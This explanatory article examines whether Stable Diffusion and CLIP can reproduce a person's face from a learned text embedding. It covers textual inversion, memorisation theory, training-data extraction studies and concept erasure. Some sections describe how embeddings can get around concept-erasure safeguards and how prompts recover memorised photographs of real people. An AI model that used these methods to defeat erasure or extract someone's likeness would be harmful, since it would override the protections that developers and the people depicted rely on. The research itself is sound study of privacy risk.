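# Can Stable Diffusion and CLIP reproduce a person's likeness from a learned text embedding without that person's images in the training set?

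## How Stable Diffusion turns a name or an embedding into a face

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate pictures from a text description, called a prompt. The first version came out in 2022 and follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Its developers trained it on pictures from LAION, public lists that pair billions of web image links with captions. Many of those pictures show people, and the model can draw some of these people from their names alone. For others, users can fit a text embedding to a few photographs of the person. The embedding is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the prompt.

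Can a learned text embedding produce a recognisable face if the model never trained on a picture of that person? The answer would help show which part of the system encodes a likeness, and how well removing someone's photographs from the training set prevents the model from reproducing their face.

Much of the research on likeness still uses Stable Diffusion 1, an old model, because both the model and its training data are open to inspection. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) give this reason for their own choice.

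### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion uses three parts to generate an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A second network, the denoiser, uses those vectors to turn random noise into a small coded image, and a decoder expands the code into a full picture. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, shows how the parts of version 1.4 process the prompt "A picture of a puppy". A person's name goes through the same stages.

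First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each one's number in a vocabulary of 49,408 entries. "Puppy", for example, is number 6829. A rare surname usually has no entry of its own, so the tokenizer breaks it into several fragments. The sequence always has 77 places. Start and end markers take up two, and the model discards any of the user's tokens beyond the remaining 75, as *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) explains.

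Each token number points to a row of 768 numbers in a table. This row is the token's input vector, and the encoder adds a second vector to it to mark the token's position. The input vector doesn't have to belong to a real word, because the model will produce an image from any 768 numbers. In the Calvin notebook, replacing the row for "puppy" with the row for "cat" changes the animal in the picture, and averaging the rows for "puppy" and "skunk" gives a creature halfway between the two.

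The text encoder then turns the 77 input vectors into 77 new vectors, again of 768 numbers each. Each output vector depends on the inputs at its own position and earlier ones, but not on later ones. In a full name, the output at the surname therefore also reflects the first name, and every later output reflects both.

This text encoder is one half of CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million captioned images. One network reads pictures, the other reads captions, and each produces a vector. In a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs there are $N^2$ ways to match a picture with a caption, of which $N$ are right. Training raises the cosine similarity of the right matches and lowers that of the other $N^2-N$. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied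 by a learned scale, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the model picks the right caption for a picture, and the second measures how well it picks the right picture for a caption. Each batch has 32,768 pairs, so fine distinctions help the model find the right match. When captions name the person pictured, placing the name's embedding close to the face's embedding lowers the loss.

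Stable Diffusion 1 uses only CLIP's text encoder. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes this encoder as fixed, meaning that its weights did not change during Stable Diffusion's training. CLIP's own training loss uses a single summary vector per caption, read at the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion uses all 77 of the encoder's output vectors.

### From noise to a picture

The denoiser works on a compressed form of the image, called the latent. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, reduces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels to a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 (16,384) numbers, 48 times fewer than the 786,432 in the original. To make a new picture, the model fills a latent of this size with random noise. The denoiser, a U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1, estimates the noise, and a scheduler subtracts part of it. This cycle repeats, 30 times in the Calvin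 example, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the result into pixels.

The text enters at every one of those steps, through layers of cross-attention. For each region of the unfinished picture the denoiser computes a query vector, and for each of the 77 text vectors it computes a key and a value:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y),$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

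Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $\varphi(z_t)$ the denoiser's internal representation of it, $y$ the prompt, $\tau(y)$ the text encoder's output and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The product of a query and a key measures how well a region and a text vector match. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one across the text, and the region receives the weighted sum of the values. This lets the model align particular regions with particular words (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*). For example, the patch where a face is forming can draw heavily on the vectors for a name while the background draws on "beach".

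CLIP supplies the vector for a name, and the denoiser's weights, including $W_K$ and $W_V$, determine how that vector affects the picture.

One further device strengthens the text. At each step the denoiser makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the model exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

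A typical value of $w$ is 7.5. Whatever a name contributes to the picture, guidance of this kind amplifies.

Newer models have changed most of these parts. SDXL reads the prompt with two CLIP-type encoders, and Flux replaces the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image together, as Buchanan and colleagues describe. Other models, including Imagen and PixArt, take their text vectors from T5-XXL, a language model with 4.7 billion parameters, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025). T5 learned from text alone, so it cannot have learned which face goes with which name. Findings about how much CLIP contributes to a likeness therefore do not automatically apply to models that use T5.

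### What the denoiser learns, and what textual inversion adds

Training runs the process backwards. Take a picture from the training set, compress it to a latent $z_0$ and spoil it with a random amount of noise. In the recipe that *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) gives, the noisy latent $z_t$ is the sum of two parts. One is the clean latent $z_0$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the other is random noise $\epsilon$ multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the step number $t$ rises, so the picture fades and the noise takes over. The denoiser sees the spoiled latent, the step number and the caption, and has to say what noise went in. The loss is its average squared error:

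$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder and denoiser together on this loss. In Stable Diffusion 1, the text encoder is CLIP, which stays fixed, so training changes only the denoiser's weights $\theta$.

The loss has no term for people or identity, so the denoiser learns to associate a name with a face only to the extent that the name helps it predict the noise in images whose captions include that name. At high noise levels, where the face is barely visible, the caption may be the denoiser's best clue.

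Textual inversion uses the same loss for a different purpose. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced the method to let people put their own objects into generated scenes, a favourite toy or a particular cat. They take three to five reference photographs, invent a word for the subject, give it an input vector $v$, and look for the vector that makes the loss on those photographs smallest:

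$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau_v(y)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The latents $z_0$ now come from the reference photographs, $y$ is a neutral sentence such as "A photo of" followed by the new word, and $\tau_v(y)$ is the text encoder's output when that word has the input vector $v$. Only the 768 numbers in $v$ change, while every weight in the model stays fixed, including the denoiser weights that were adjusted during training.

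Gal and colleagues first tested the method on an earlier latent diffusion model with a different text encoder, BERT, rather than on Stable Diffusion. Stenbit and lukewood (2022), in *Teach StableDiffusion new concepts via Textual Inversion*, apply the same procedure to Stable Diffusion, with a cat doll as the subject. They add one row to the table of input vectors and keep the others fixed. The new row starts as a copy of the row for "cat", so before any fitting the model draws a cat. Over the first twelve rounds of fitting, the loss varied between about 0.135 and 0.174 without falling steadily, probably because the amount of noise varies randomly between examples and hides small gains. The loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has captured a likeness, and someone has to look at the images or measure them.

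Textual inversion uses photographs of the person to adjust the embedding vector, so it supplies information about the face even if the training set contained no images of that person. A good portrait produced from the embedding therefore does not show that the model was trained on images of them.

A single input vector has about a twentieth as many numbers as the latent of one picture, so it can hardly hold the photographs it was learned from. It can only steer a fixed network towards something the network is already able to draw. But face-recognition systems commonly represent a face with 512 numbers and tell people apart quite well, so the vector's short length does not rule out a likeness. Success depends on whether some vector makes the fixed model draw this particular face and whether the search can find that vector.

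Other methods store the likeness elsewhere. DreamBooth also starts from three to five pictures, but it puts the person into the model's weights by retraining them. The later methods PhotoMaker and InstantID use a separate encoder, often one built for face recognition, to extract an identity vector from a reference picture in a single pass. The success of these methods is weak evidence of what a 768-number word embedding can do in an unaltered model.

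### Copying a picture and knowing a face

Three different things can happen when a model draws a person, and "memorisation" often serves for more than one of them.

Image memorisation is the nearly unchanged reproduction of a particular training image, with the same pose, light and backdrop. At release, CompVis acknowledged "some degree of memorization" for images that appeared more than once in the training data, from which the developers had not removed duplicates. A publicity portrait that appears on hundreds of websites is the sort of picture at risk.

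In identity memorisation, a model learns a real person's face in training and produces it recognisably in new pictures when given the person's name. Verma and colleagues, who call this imitation, prompted Stable Diffusion with celebrities' names and worded the prompts differently from the training captions to avoid getting copies of training images. The model produced the faces of the most photographed celebrities in pictures that were not in the training set. Identity memorisation can overlap with the copying of training images, since the model may reproduce a much-copied portrait when given the name of a person known mainly from that portrait.

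An image model generalises when it produces images of the same kind as its training data without depending on any one training image. The sample prompt on the Stable Diffusion model card is "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars". Nobody has photographed that scene, but the model can combine astronauts, horses and red deserts because its training images include all three. The equivalent for faces is a convincing portrait of a middle-aged man who does not exist.

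Successfully reproducing the likeness of a person missing from the training set would count as generalisation, with the reference photographs supplying the identity. If the embedding instead reproduces one of those photographs almost unchanged, that is also copying, but not memorisation in training, because the model never trained on the photograph.

### What a face similarity score can show

To judge at scale whether two pictures show the same person, researchers use face similarity. A face-recognition network converts each face into a vector, trained so that pictures of one person land close together, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

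$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The similarity score can run from −1 to 1, but in practice it does not come close to 1. Verma and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of each celebrity with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and averaged their similarity to that person's training photographs. The averages ranged from about 0, for people with few training images, to 0.5, for those with the most. A score of 0.5 is therefore a strong result. Scores also depend on the recognition network, so those from studies that use different networks are not directly comparable.

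Verma and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how closely generated pictures of 40 celebrities resembled real photographs, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the automatic scores. This is good reason to trust the scores for ranking people by resemblance, but it doesn't establish a score above which a picture counts as a person's likeness. The evidence also comes only from celebrities, not private individuals.

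The recognition network also makes errors. Verma and colleagues first used FaceNet, but it was poor at distinguishing individuals in certain demographic groups, which distorted the scores so much that they switched to another network. With a network like FaceNet, a generated stranger of the right age, sex and ethnicity could be scored as a match for the target. A careful test therefore needs to compare the results with a baseline score, which unrelated people of similar appearance get against the same photographs.

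A set of 1,000 pictures with a low average score can also include a few excellent likenesses, and a few may be enough to matter to the person concerned. A high score doesn't distinguish a new portrait from a copied photograph, since both show the right face. Scores are evidence of likeness, but explaining how the likeness came about requires knowing what the model trained on and what went into the prompt.

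### Three questions about an absent person

Discussions of whether a model "can still make" someone often run together three questions:

1. Does the person's name yield their face in a model that never saw them?
2. Does an embedding fitted to their photographs do so in such a model?
3. Does an embedding fitted on one model still work on another trained without them?

A name contains no image of the person, so if neither CLIP nor the denoiser was trained on images of them, the name can at most suggest a sex, a region or a generation, and any closer resemblance is luck. The person must be absent from both networks' training data because the two learned from different datasets.

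Fitting an embedding is a much stronger test of the model's general ability to depict faces, because photographs of the person guide the search. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, point out that if textual inversion could produce entirely new concepts, then even filtering the data before training might not stop a model from producing harmful or copyrighted content. In that case, filtering out a person's images might not stop it from producing their face either.

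A learned embedding works only with the text encoder used to fit it. All versions of Stable Diffusion 1 share one fixed encoder, so an embedding from one version produces the same 77 encoder outputs in another, and only the denoiser's response can differ. Stable Diffusion 2 uses a different encoder with vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the embedding does not fit. If an embedding fits but the face does not appear, the second denoiser may not have learned the person's face, or it may just respond differently to the same vector. Transferring the embedding of someone whose images were in both models' training sets would help distinguish these explanations.

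*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for models with erased concepts. It separately tests embeddings fitted on the altered model and embeddings carried over from the original. The targets are ten everyday classes of object, such as airplanes. The altered models had all trained on those objects before the erasure, so the results don't show whether an embedding can reproduce something that was never in the training set.

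### Four meanings of "removed"

A company that says it has removed a person from a model may have done any of four things.

The developer may have filtered out the person's photographs before training, making them held-out data that never affected the weights. This is the clearest case, provided the filter works. Pham and colleagues warn that filters miss much of what they should catch. A search by name will miss photographs whose captions omit the name or spell it differently.

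A developer may have trained a model with the photographs, deleted them, and retrained without them. If the retraining starts from scratch, the new weights contain nothing learned from those photographs. But the old model may still be in circulation, along with embeddings that people fitted on it, so it matters in practice whether an embedding can be moved from one model to another. The starting weights also need checking. Stable Diffusion 1.2 continued from the weights of 1.1, and 1.3 from those of 1.2, so dropping a person's pictures at one of those later stages would have left in place whatever the model had learned from them earlier. Full retraining is expensive and, according to Weng and colleagues, often lowers image quality, so developers look for cheaper methods.

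An option that needs less computing is concept erasure, which changes a trained model, or how it is run, so that it no longer produces a chosen person, object or style. Some methods adjust the denoiser's weights, often in the cross-attention layers, and others steer each denoising step away from the target. The model was trained on images of the person, and erasure tries to undo or suppress what it learned. If a learned embedding then reproduces the face, the likeness may come from knowledge that survived the erasure, from the reference photographs used to learn the embedding, or from both. We can distinguish these only by comparing the result with that of a model never trained on images of the person.

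Finally, the company may have blocked the name at the prompt. The service then refuses the request, while the model itself is unchanged. Such a block can matter a great deal to the person it protects, but a refused prompt is not evidence of what the weights contain.

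## Why a diffusion model copies some images and generalises from others

The training loss of a diffusion model does not reward novelty. A denoiser that minimised it perfectly could produce only its training images. Real models produce new pictures, so they must minimise the loss imperfectly. How they differ from the perfect solution determines whether they can produce a face that was never in the training set.

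### The perfect denoiser

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out why perfect training leads to copying. Leave captions aside for the moment, and let the training set consist of $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The denoiser receives a noisy image $z=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, so estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean image. Several training images could have led to the same $z$, each with different noise. Under a squared-error loss, the best estimate is the average of these candidates, weighted by their probability. Because the noise is Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives the weights exactly:

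$$\hat x(z,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|z-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\|z-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}.$$

At high noise, the training images have nearly equal weights, so the estimate is a blurred average of the whole training set. As the noise falls, almost all the weight shifts to the nearest training image.

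Suppose that each image has a single pixel and that the training set holds two images, one black (−1) and one white (+1). The formula then reduces to $\hat x=\tanh\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$. If the noisy value is $z=0.3$, slightly on the white side, then at $\bar\alpha_t=0.1$, where $z$ is mostly noise, white gets 55% of the weight and the estimate is 0.11, a middling grey. For the same $z$, white gets 70% at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and 99.7% at $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. During generation $z$ also moves towards white, which raises the weight on white further. The process ends at white or, if it starts on the other side, at black. It practically never ends at the grey halfway between them. Adding a third training image would only add a third possible result.

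For the same reason, the formula cannot produce a face halfway between two training faces. Duplicates are risky because a portrait that appears 100 times in the training set has 100 terms in the formula's sum, so far more of the possible starting noise leads to it.

Given a caption, the perfect denoiser averages over only the training images that share it. If a name appeared with only five photographs, the denoiser could produce only those five for that name. No training caption produced the learned embedding, so the loss doesn't constrain the denoiser's output for it. A real network's output then depends entirely on how it extends what it learned from other captions.

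In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) measured how far real networks are from the perfect denoiser. They generated images from the same noise with a trained network and several substitutes, then compared the results by $r^2$, which is 1 when two sets of images match perfectly. On small face photographs, the perfect denoiser scored 0.06 against the trained network, while a second network with a different architecture scored 0.94. Networks therefore depart from the perfect denoiser in nearly the same way, and this can hold even when they train on separate parts of a dataset.

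### New images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace the departure to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters. The first is locality, meaning the network computes each output pixel from a limited patch around it. The second is equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network can't treat a patch differently based on its position.

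They derived the best denoiser that obeys these limits. With locality alone, its output is still a weighted average of training images, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on the surrounding patch. One corner of the picture can then come to resemble one training image while the opposite corner comes to resemble another. Adding equivariance lets a patch match training patches from anywhere in the frame.

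Their simplest illustration again uses a training set of one black and one white image, now with many pixels each. With patches of three by three pixels, the local denoiser can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. These patterns include stripes two pixels wide and many irregular blotches, and their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the image.

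Kamb and Ganguli then compared these formulas with trained networks, image by image. For the best-matching architecture on each of four datasets, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96. One dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. A U-Net trained on these faces better matched the version without equivariance, with an $r^2$ of about 0.90, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every portrait and the network learned to use position. In this account, a new face is a mosaic, with an eye region close to one training portrait and a jaw close to another.

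The close agreement covers only small networks without attention. When Kamb and Ganguli tried the formula on a network with attention layers, trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, the median agreement fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. Stable Diffusion's denoiser also has attention layers, and it works on latents rather than pixels. Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other, which is probably necessary for generating a consistent face.

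Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also dispute where locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, they found similar locality in the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional architecture. They attribute it to the images themselves, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. On specialised datasets, the patterns looked very different and followed the main directions in which the images vary.

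The linear denoiser is worth a closer look because it shows how a model could handle a face it has never seen. It uses only the average training image and the directions of variation around it. If the training images have variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$, the linear denoiser keeps this fraction of whatever deviation from the average it finds in the noisy image:

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\lambda_k}{\bar\alpha_t\,\lambda_k+1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

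Strong variation, such as the direction of the light or the outline of the hair, survives even heavy noise, while faint variation survives only near the end of denoising, when little noise is left. A new face is not a special problem if it differs from the average face in the same ways that the training faces do. In tests by Niedoba and colleagues, this simple filter reached an $r^2$ of 0.73 on faces, compared with 0.72 for Kamb and Ganguli's local formula.

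All these scores compare pixels. Light, pose and background account for much of the variation between portraits, so a method could score 0.73 and still fail to reproduce the person's likeness. Niedoba and colleagues saw a large gap in quality. Images from the patch-based formulas had roughly the right layout but lacked overall coherence.

The physicist Giulio Biroli, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, called the locality account very important but "not the whole story". Biroli also helped develop another explanation, which starts from how long a model is trained.

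### Copying comes later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA portraits of 32 by 32 pixels. They saved each network at intervals during training and generated 10,000 pictures from each saved version. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

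The network started producing good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. It started copying training images later, after roughly 300 steps for each image in the set. By that rule, copying starts at about 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits and at almost 10 million for the largest set. The network generalises between these two points, and this period is longer for larger datasets.

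Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image at every step, so all the networks had seen each image equally often. Larger training sets still delayed copying, so the delay wasn't caused by the network seeing each image fewer times. Their explanation is that the perfect denoiser has a smooth part, which almost any large sample of faces would produce, and a jagged part that depends on the particular images. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more images. Wider networks reached both stages sooner. If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent the jagged part at all and doesn't start copying, however long it trains.

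According to *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), a second group independently confirmed the widening interval using a different mathematical argument. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, say large models don't copy wholesale because doing so would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. They regard that question as largely resolved, but consider it much less clear what a network learns before copying begins. When they trained models on small pictures of objects and animals, image quality improved, worsened and improved again, which existing theory had not predicted.

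Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, dispute the clean division into two stages. They trained networks on non-overlapping sets of 1,024 CelebA portraits and gave them the same starting noise. The networks' outputs were most alike early in training. Each network's outputs then became more like its own training faces and less like the other networks' outputs, while the loss on unseen portraits was still falling. By the usual test, fewer than one output in a thousand was a copy. Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the divergence to networks learning broad structure first, which hardly depends on which portraits are in the set, and then finer features, which depend increasingly on individual examples.

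This could make it harder to reproduce the likeness of someone who isn't in the training set. Fine features distinguish one man of forty from another, and the network relies most on the people in its training images when it draws those features. A model could pass every test for copying and still make an unfamiliar face look more like one it trained on. However, the experiment used tiny pictures and small training sets, and Bonnaire and colleagues' results suggest that a larger set would weaken or delay the effect.

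### An address or a store of content

If a model has learned how faces vary, it may be able to generate a face that was absent from its training images, and a learned embedding could guide it to that face. Can a single word vector hold enough information to do this?

Picking one person from a known list of 8 billion takes $\log_2(8\times10^9)\approx 33$ bits. A vector of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 12,288 bits, about 370 times as many. Even if only the sign of each number mattered, there would be $2^{768}$ combinations, or about $10^{231}$.

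These figures prove little, because 33 bits are enough to identify a person only if the list of people already exists, just as a shelf mark leads to a book only if the library owns it. A short vector could work this way for a celebrity with thousands of training photographs. The weights would contain the details of the face, and the embedding would only locate them. For someone whose photographs were never in the training set, the weights contain no stored face to locate.

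At the other extreme, the embedding could store everything about the face itself. The denoiser's weights already encode what skin, eyes and hair look like, so the embedding has to supply only what distinguishes this person from others. If faces vary along 100 independent directions and a recognisable likeness needs five bits of precision in each, the description takes 500 bits. These numbers are only an illustration, but 500 bits is many more than an index needs and still a small part of the vector's nominal capacity.

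For a person absent from the training set, the embedding would have to specify a face the model never saw, among those its weights can generate. A small change to the embedding should then produce a similar face. If the embedding instead retrieved a memorised image, a small change could produce an unrelated one.

Nominal capacity also doesn't measure how the denoiser responds to the word vector. If $G(v)$ is the picture that the model produces from word vector $v$ and some fixed noise, a small change $\delta$ to the vector changes the picture by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$. Directions in which $J\delta$ is close to zero carry no usable information. Others may alter the background, the lighting or the style without changing the face. If only 20 of the 768 directions changed the shape of a face, there would be only 20 independent ways to adjust it,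 however many bits the vector occupied. The text encoder's 77 output vectors add no freedom, since only these 768 numbers can change.

### Common and unusual faces

Some people's likenesses should be easier to reproduce than others. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) start from the formula for the perfect denoiser and ask how many training images lie near a given point. If the training set has $P$ images, and a random image has probability $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of falling within a set distance of $x$, the expected number of neighbours is $P\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. The same model can blend neighbours into new images where this number is large and collapse onto isolated training images where it is far below one, generating nothing between them.

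The experiments support this, though the change was more gradual than in the theory. Networks trained on CelebA copied isolated portraits more often than portraits with many close neighbours. Portraits with hats, which vary more than those without, also yielded more copies.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained a network on 10,000 CelebA portraits and recorded when it first reproduced each one. It reproduced portraits with common combinations of features before those with rare combinations. Before it began copying, the network also went through a phase of producing common features too often.

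The two studies define "unusual" differently. Merger and Goldt use the distance between pixels, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues use 40 labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". A person with ordinary features in front of a strange background is unusual by the first definition and typical by the second. Neither study measures how distinctive the person's face is. One study also counts how often copying happens, while the other records when it starts, so both results may be correct.

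Both studies examine the copying of training images, but their results also suggest that a model will reproduce an ordinary face more easily than an unusual one when the person is absent from the training set. The model can approximate an ordinary face by blending the many similar faces it was trained on. It has few similar faces to draw on for an unusual one, so it is likely to replace rare features with more common ones. A scar or a rare facial difference should therefore be harder to reproduce than a common nose shape. The same reasoning applies to groups that are underrepresented in the training data.

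An image that comes close to a person's face may still not look like that person. An ordinary face has many near-doubles, and an embedding could easily produce one of them instead. If the face is unusual, getting one rare feature right could make the person recognisable even if the rest is only roughly correct.

Theory does not predict a face similarity score for either case. Most of these experiments used small networks that draw faces from noise alone, without a prompt, whereas a learned embedding can push a model towards pictures it would almost never produce by chance. Measuring the similarity requires experiments on people with ordinary and unusual faces, using models whose training images are known.

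## Photographs that released models reproduce

In theory, a diffusion model is most likely to copy images that appear many times in its training set. Several groups have checked this by searching the output of Stable Diffusion and other released models for copies of training images.

### The search for exact copies

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known search, which started with the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was most likely to copy. The researchers used CLIP to find near-duplicates in the training set, then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all, each from different random noise.

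A model that draws something new should produce a different picture each time. Nasr and colleagues therefore flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical, and then compared those pictures with the training images. For two images $a$ and $b$ made up of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, they defined the distance as

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

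and counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

They found 94 copies by this measure. Checking by eye raised the reported total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the copies. One was the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, whose name alone produced a near-perfect copy of her Wikipedia portrait.

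The total excludes new pictures of real people. When Nasr and colleagues asked the model for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture of him, but the picture's distance from every training image was more than 0.3, so they did not count it. The copied portrait of Lotz doesn't show that the model could draw her riding a bicycle, because it may be able to reproduce only that one photograph.

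### Copies of part of a picture

A generated picture can also copy part of a photograph, such as a person in front of a new background. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for objects or backgrounds that also appeared in a training image. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 randomly chosen training images and used a copy-detection network to compare the generated pictures with 12 million training images. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.9%, had a similarity above 0.5, the level at which copying became common.

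The copied material always came from training images other than the one whose caption was used as the prompt. Stock phrases in the prompt often caused the copying. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it probably missed many copies.

This rate is about 60 times the rate that Nasr and colleagues found, even though they chose the most duplicated images. The difference comes largely from how each group defined a copy. The looser definition includes a matching sofa, which reveals nothing about a person.

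### Duplicates and their captions

Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered appeared at least 100 times in the training set. Their search favoured duplicates, so this alone doesn't prove that duplication causes copying. But Somepalli and colleagues started from random captions and found that the training images that the model's outputs closely matched had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image.

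Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the effect directly on faces. They trained models without text prompts on sets of 2,500 and 6,000 portraits, repeated a tenth of the portraits in each set, and generated 10,000 random pictures from each model. The supplement to *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* gives the number of training portraits that the models reproduced:

| Copies of each repeated portrait | Reproduced from the set of 2,500 (250 repeated) | Reproduced from the set of 6,000 (600 repeated) |
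|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| 10 | 237 | 186 |
| 15 | 245 | 323 |
| 20 | 231 | 375 |

Without repeated portraits, training for four times as long produced only three copies from the smaller set and none from the larger one.

Captions also affect copying in models that use text. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images. Copying increased when they repeated images with the same captions, but when they varied the captions, copying decreased as the number of repeats rose. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory. A publicity portrait that hundreds of sites publish under the same name and headline is therefore more likely to be reproduced than one that appears equally often with different descriptions.

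Removing duplicate images before training reduces copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found 71 exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1 but only four in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates. What Webster calls template copies fell less, from 45 to 21. These match most of a training image but vary in one area, such as the colour of a carpet in a shop's photograph of a room. Software that compares whole images can miss such near-duplicates.

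### Real people in shop templates

Some of these templates show people. Online shops often photograph a model once in a plain T-shirt, then use software to add hundreds of different designs to the picture. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites and combined them with simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue". With 43 of the phrases, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced at least one template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in all.

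Several of the pictures showed real people whom Yarkoni and colleagues traced to photographs on shop websites. The prompts mentioned only clothing, so a user could easily assume the person was made up.

Some outputs combined parts of several photographs, with a tattoo from one and hair from another. Someone who knows the tattoo might recognise such a picture, even though the whole image matches no single photograph.

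Yarkoni and colleagues also found template copies in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, all released in 2024, though fewer than in older models. They did not measure how often these newer models reproduce real people. Newer models are harder to study in detail because there is no large public list of the images they memorised, as there is for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Photographs that survive pruning

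A developer who knows that a model copies a photograph can prune the model, which means setting the weights that seem responsible to zero and takes little computation. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested two pruning methods in *Finding DoRI* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), using images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies almost exactly. The original captions reproduced 98% of these images before pruning, 20% after pruning with a method called NeMo, and none after pruning with one called Wanda.

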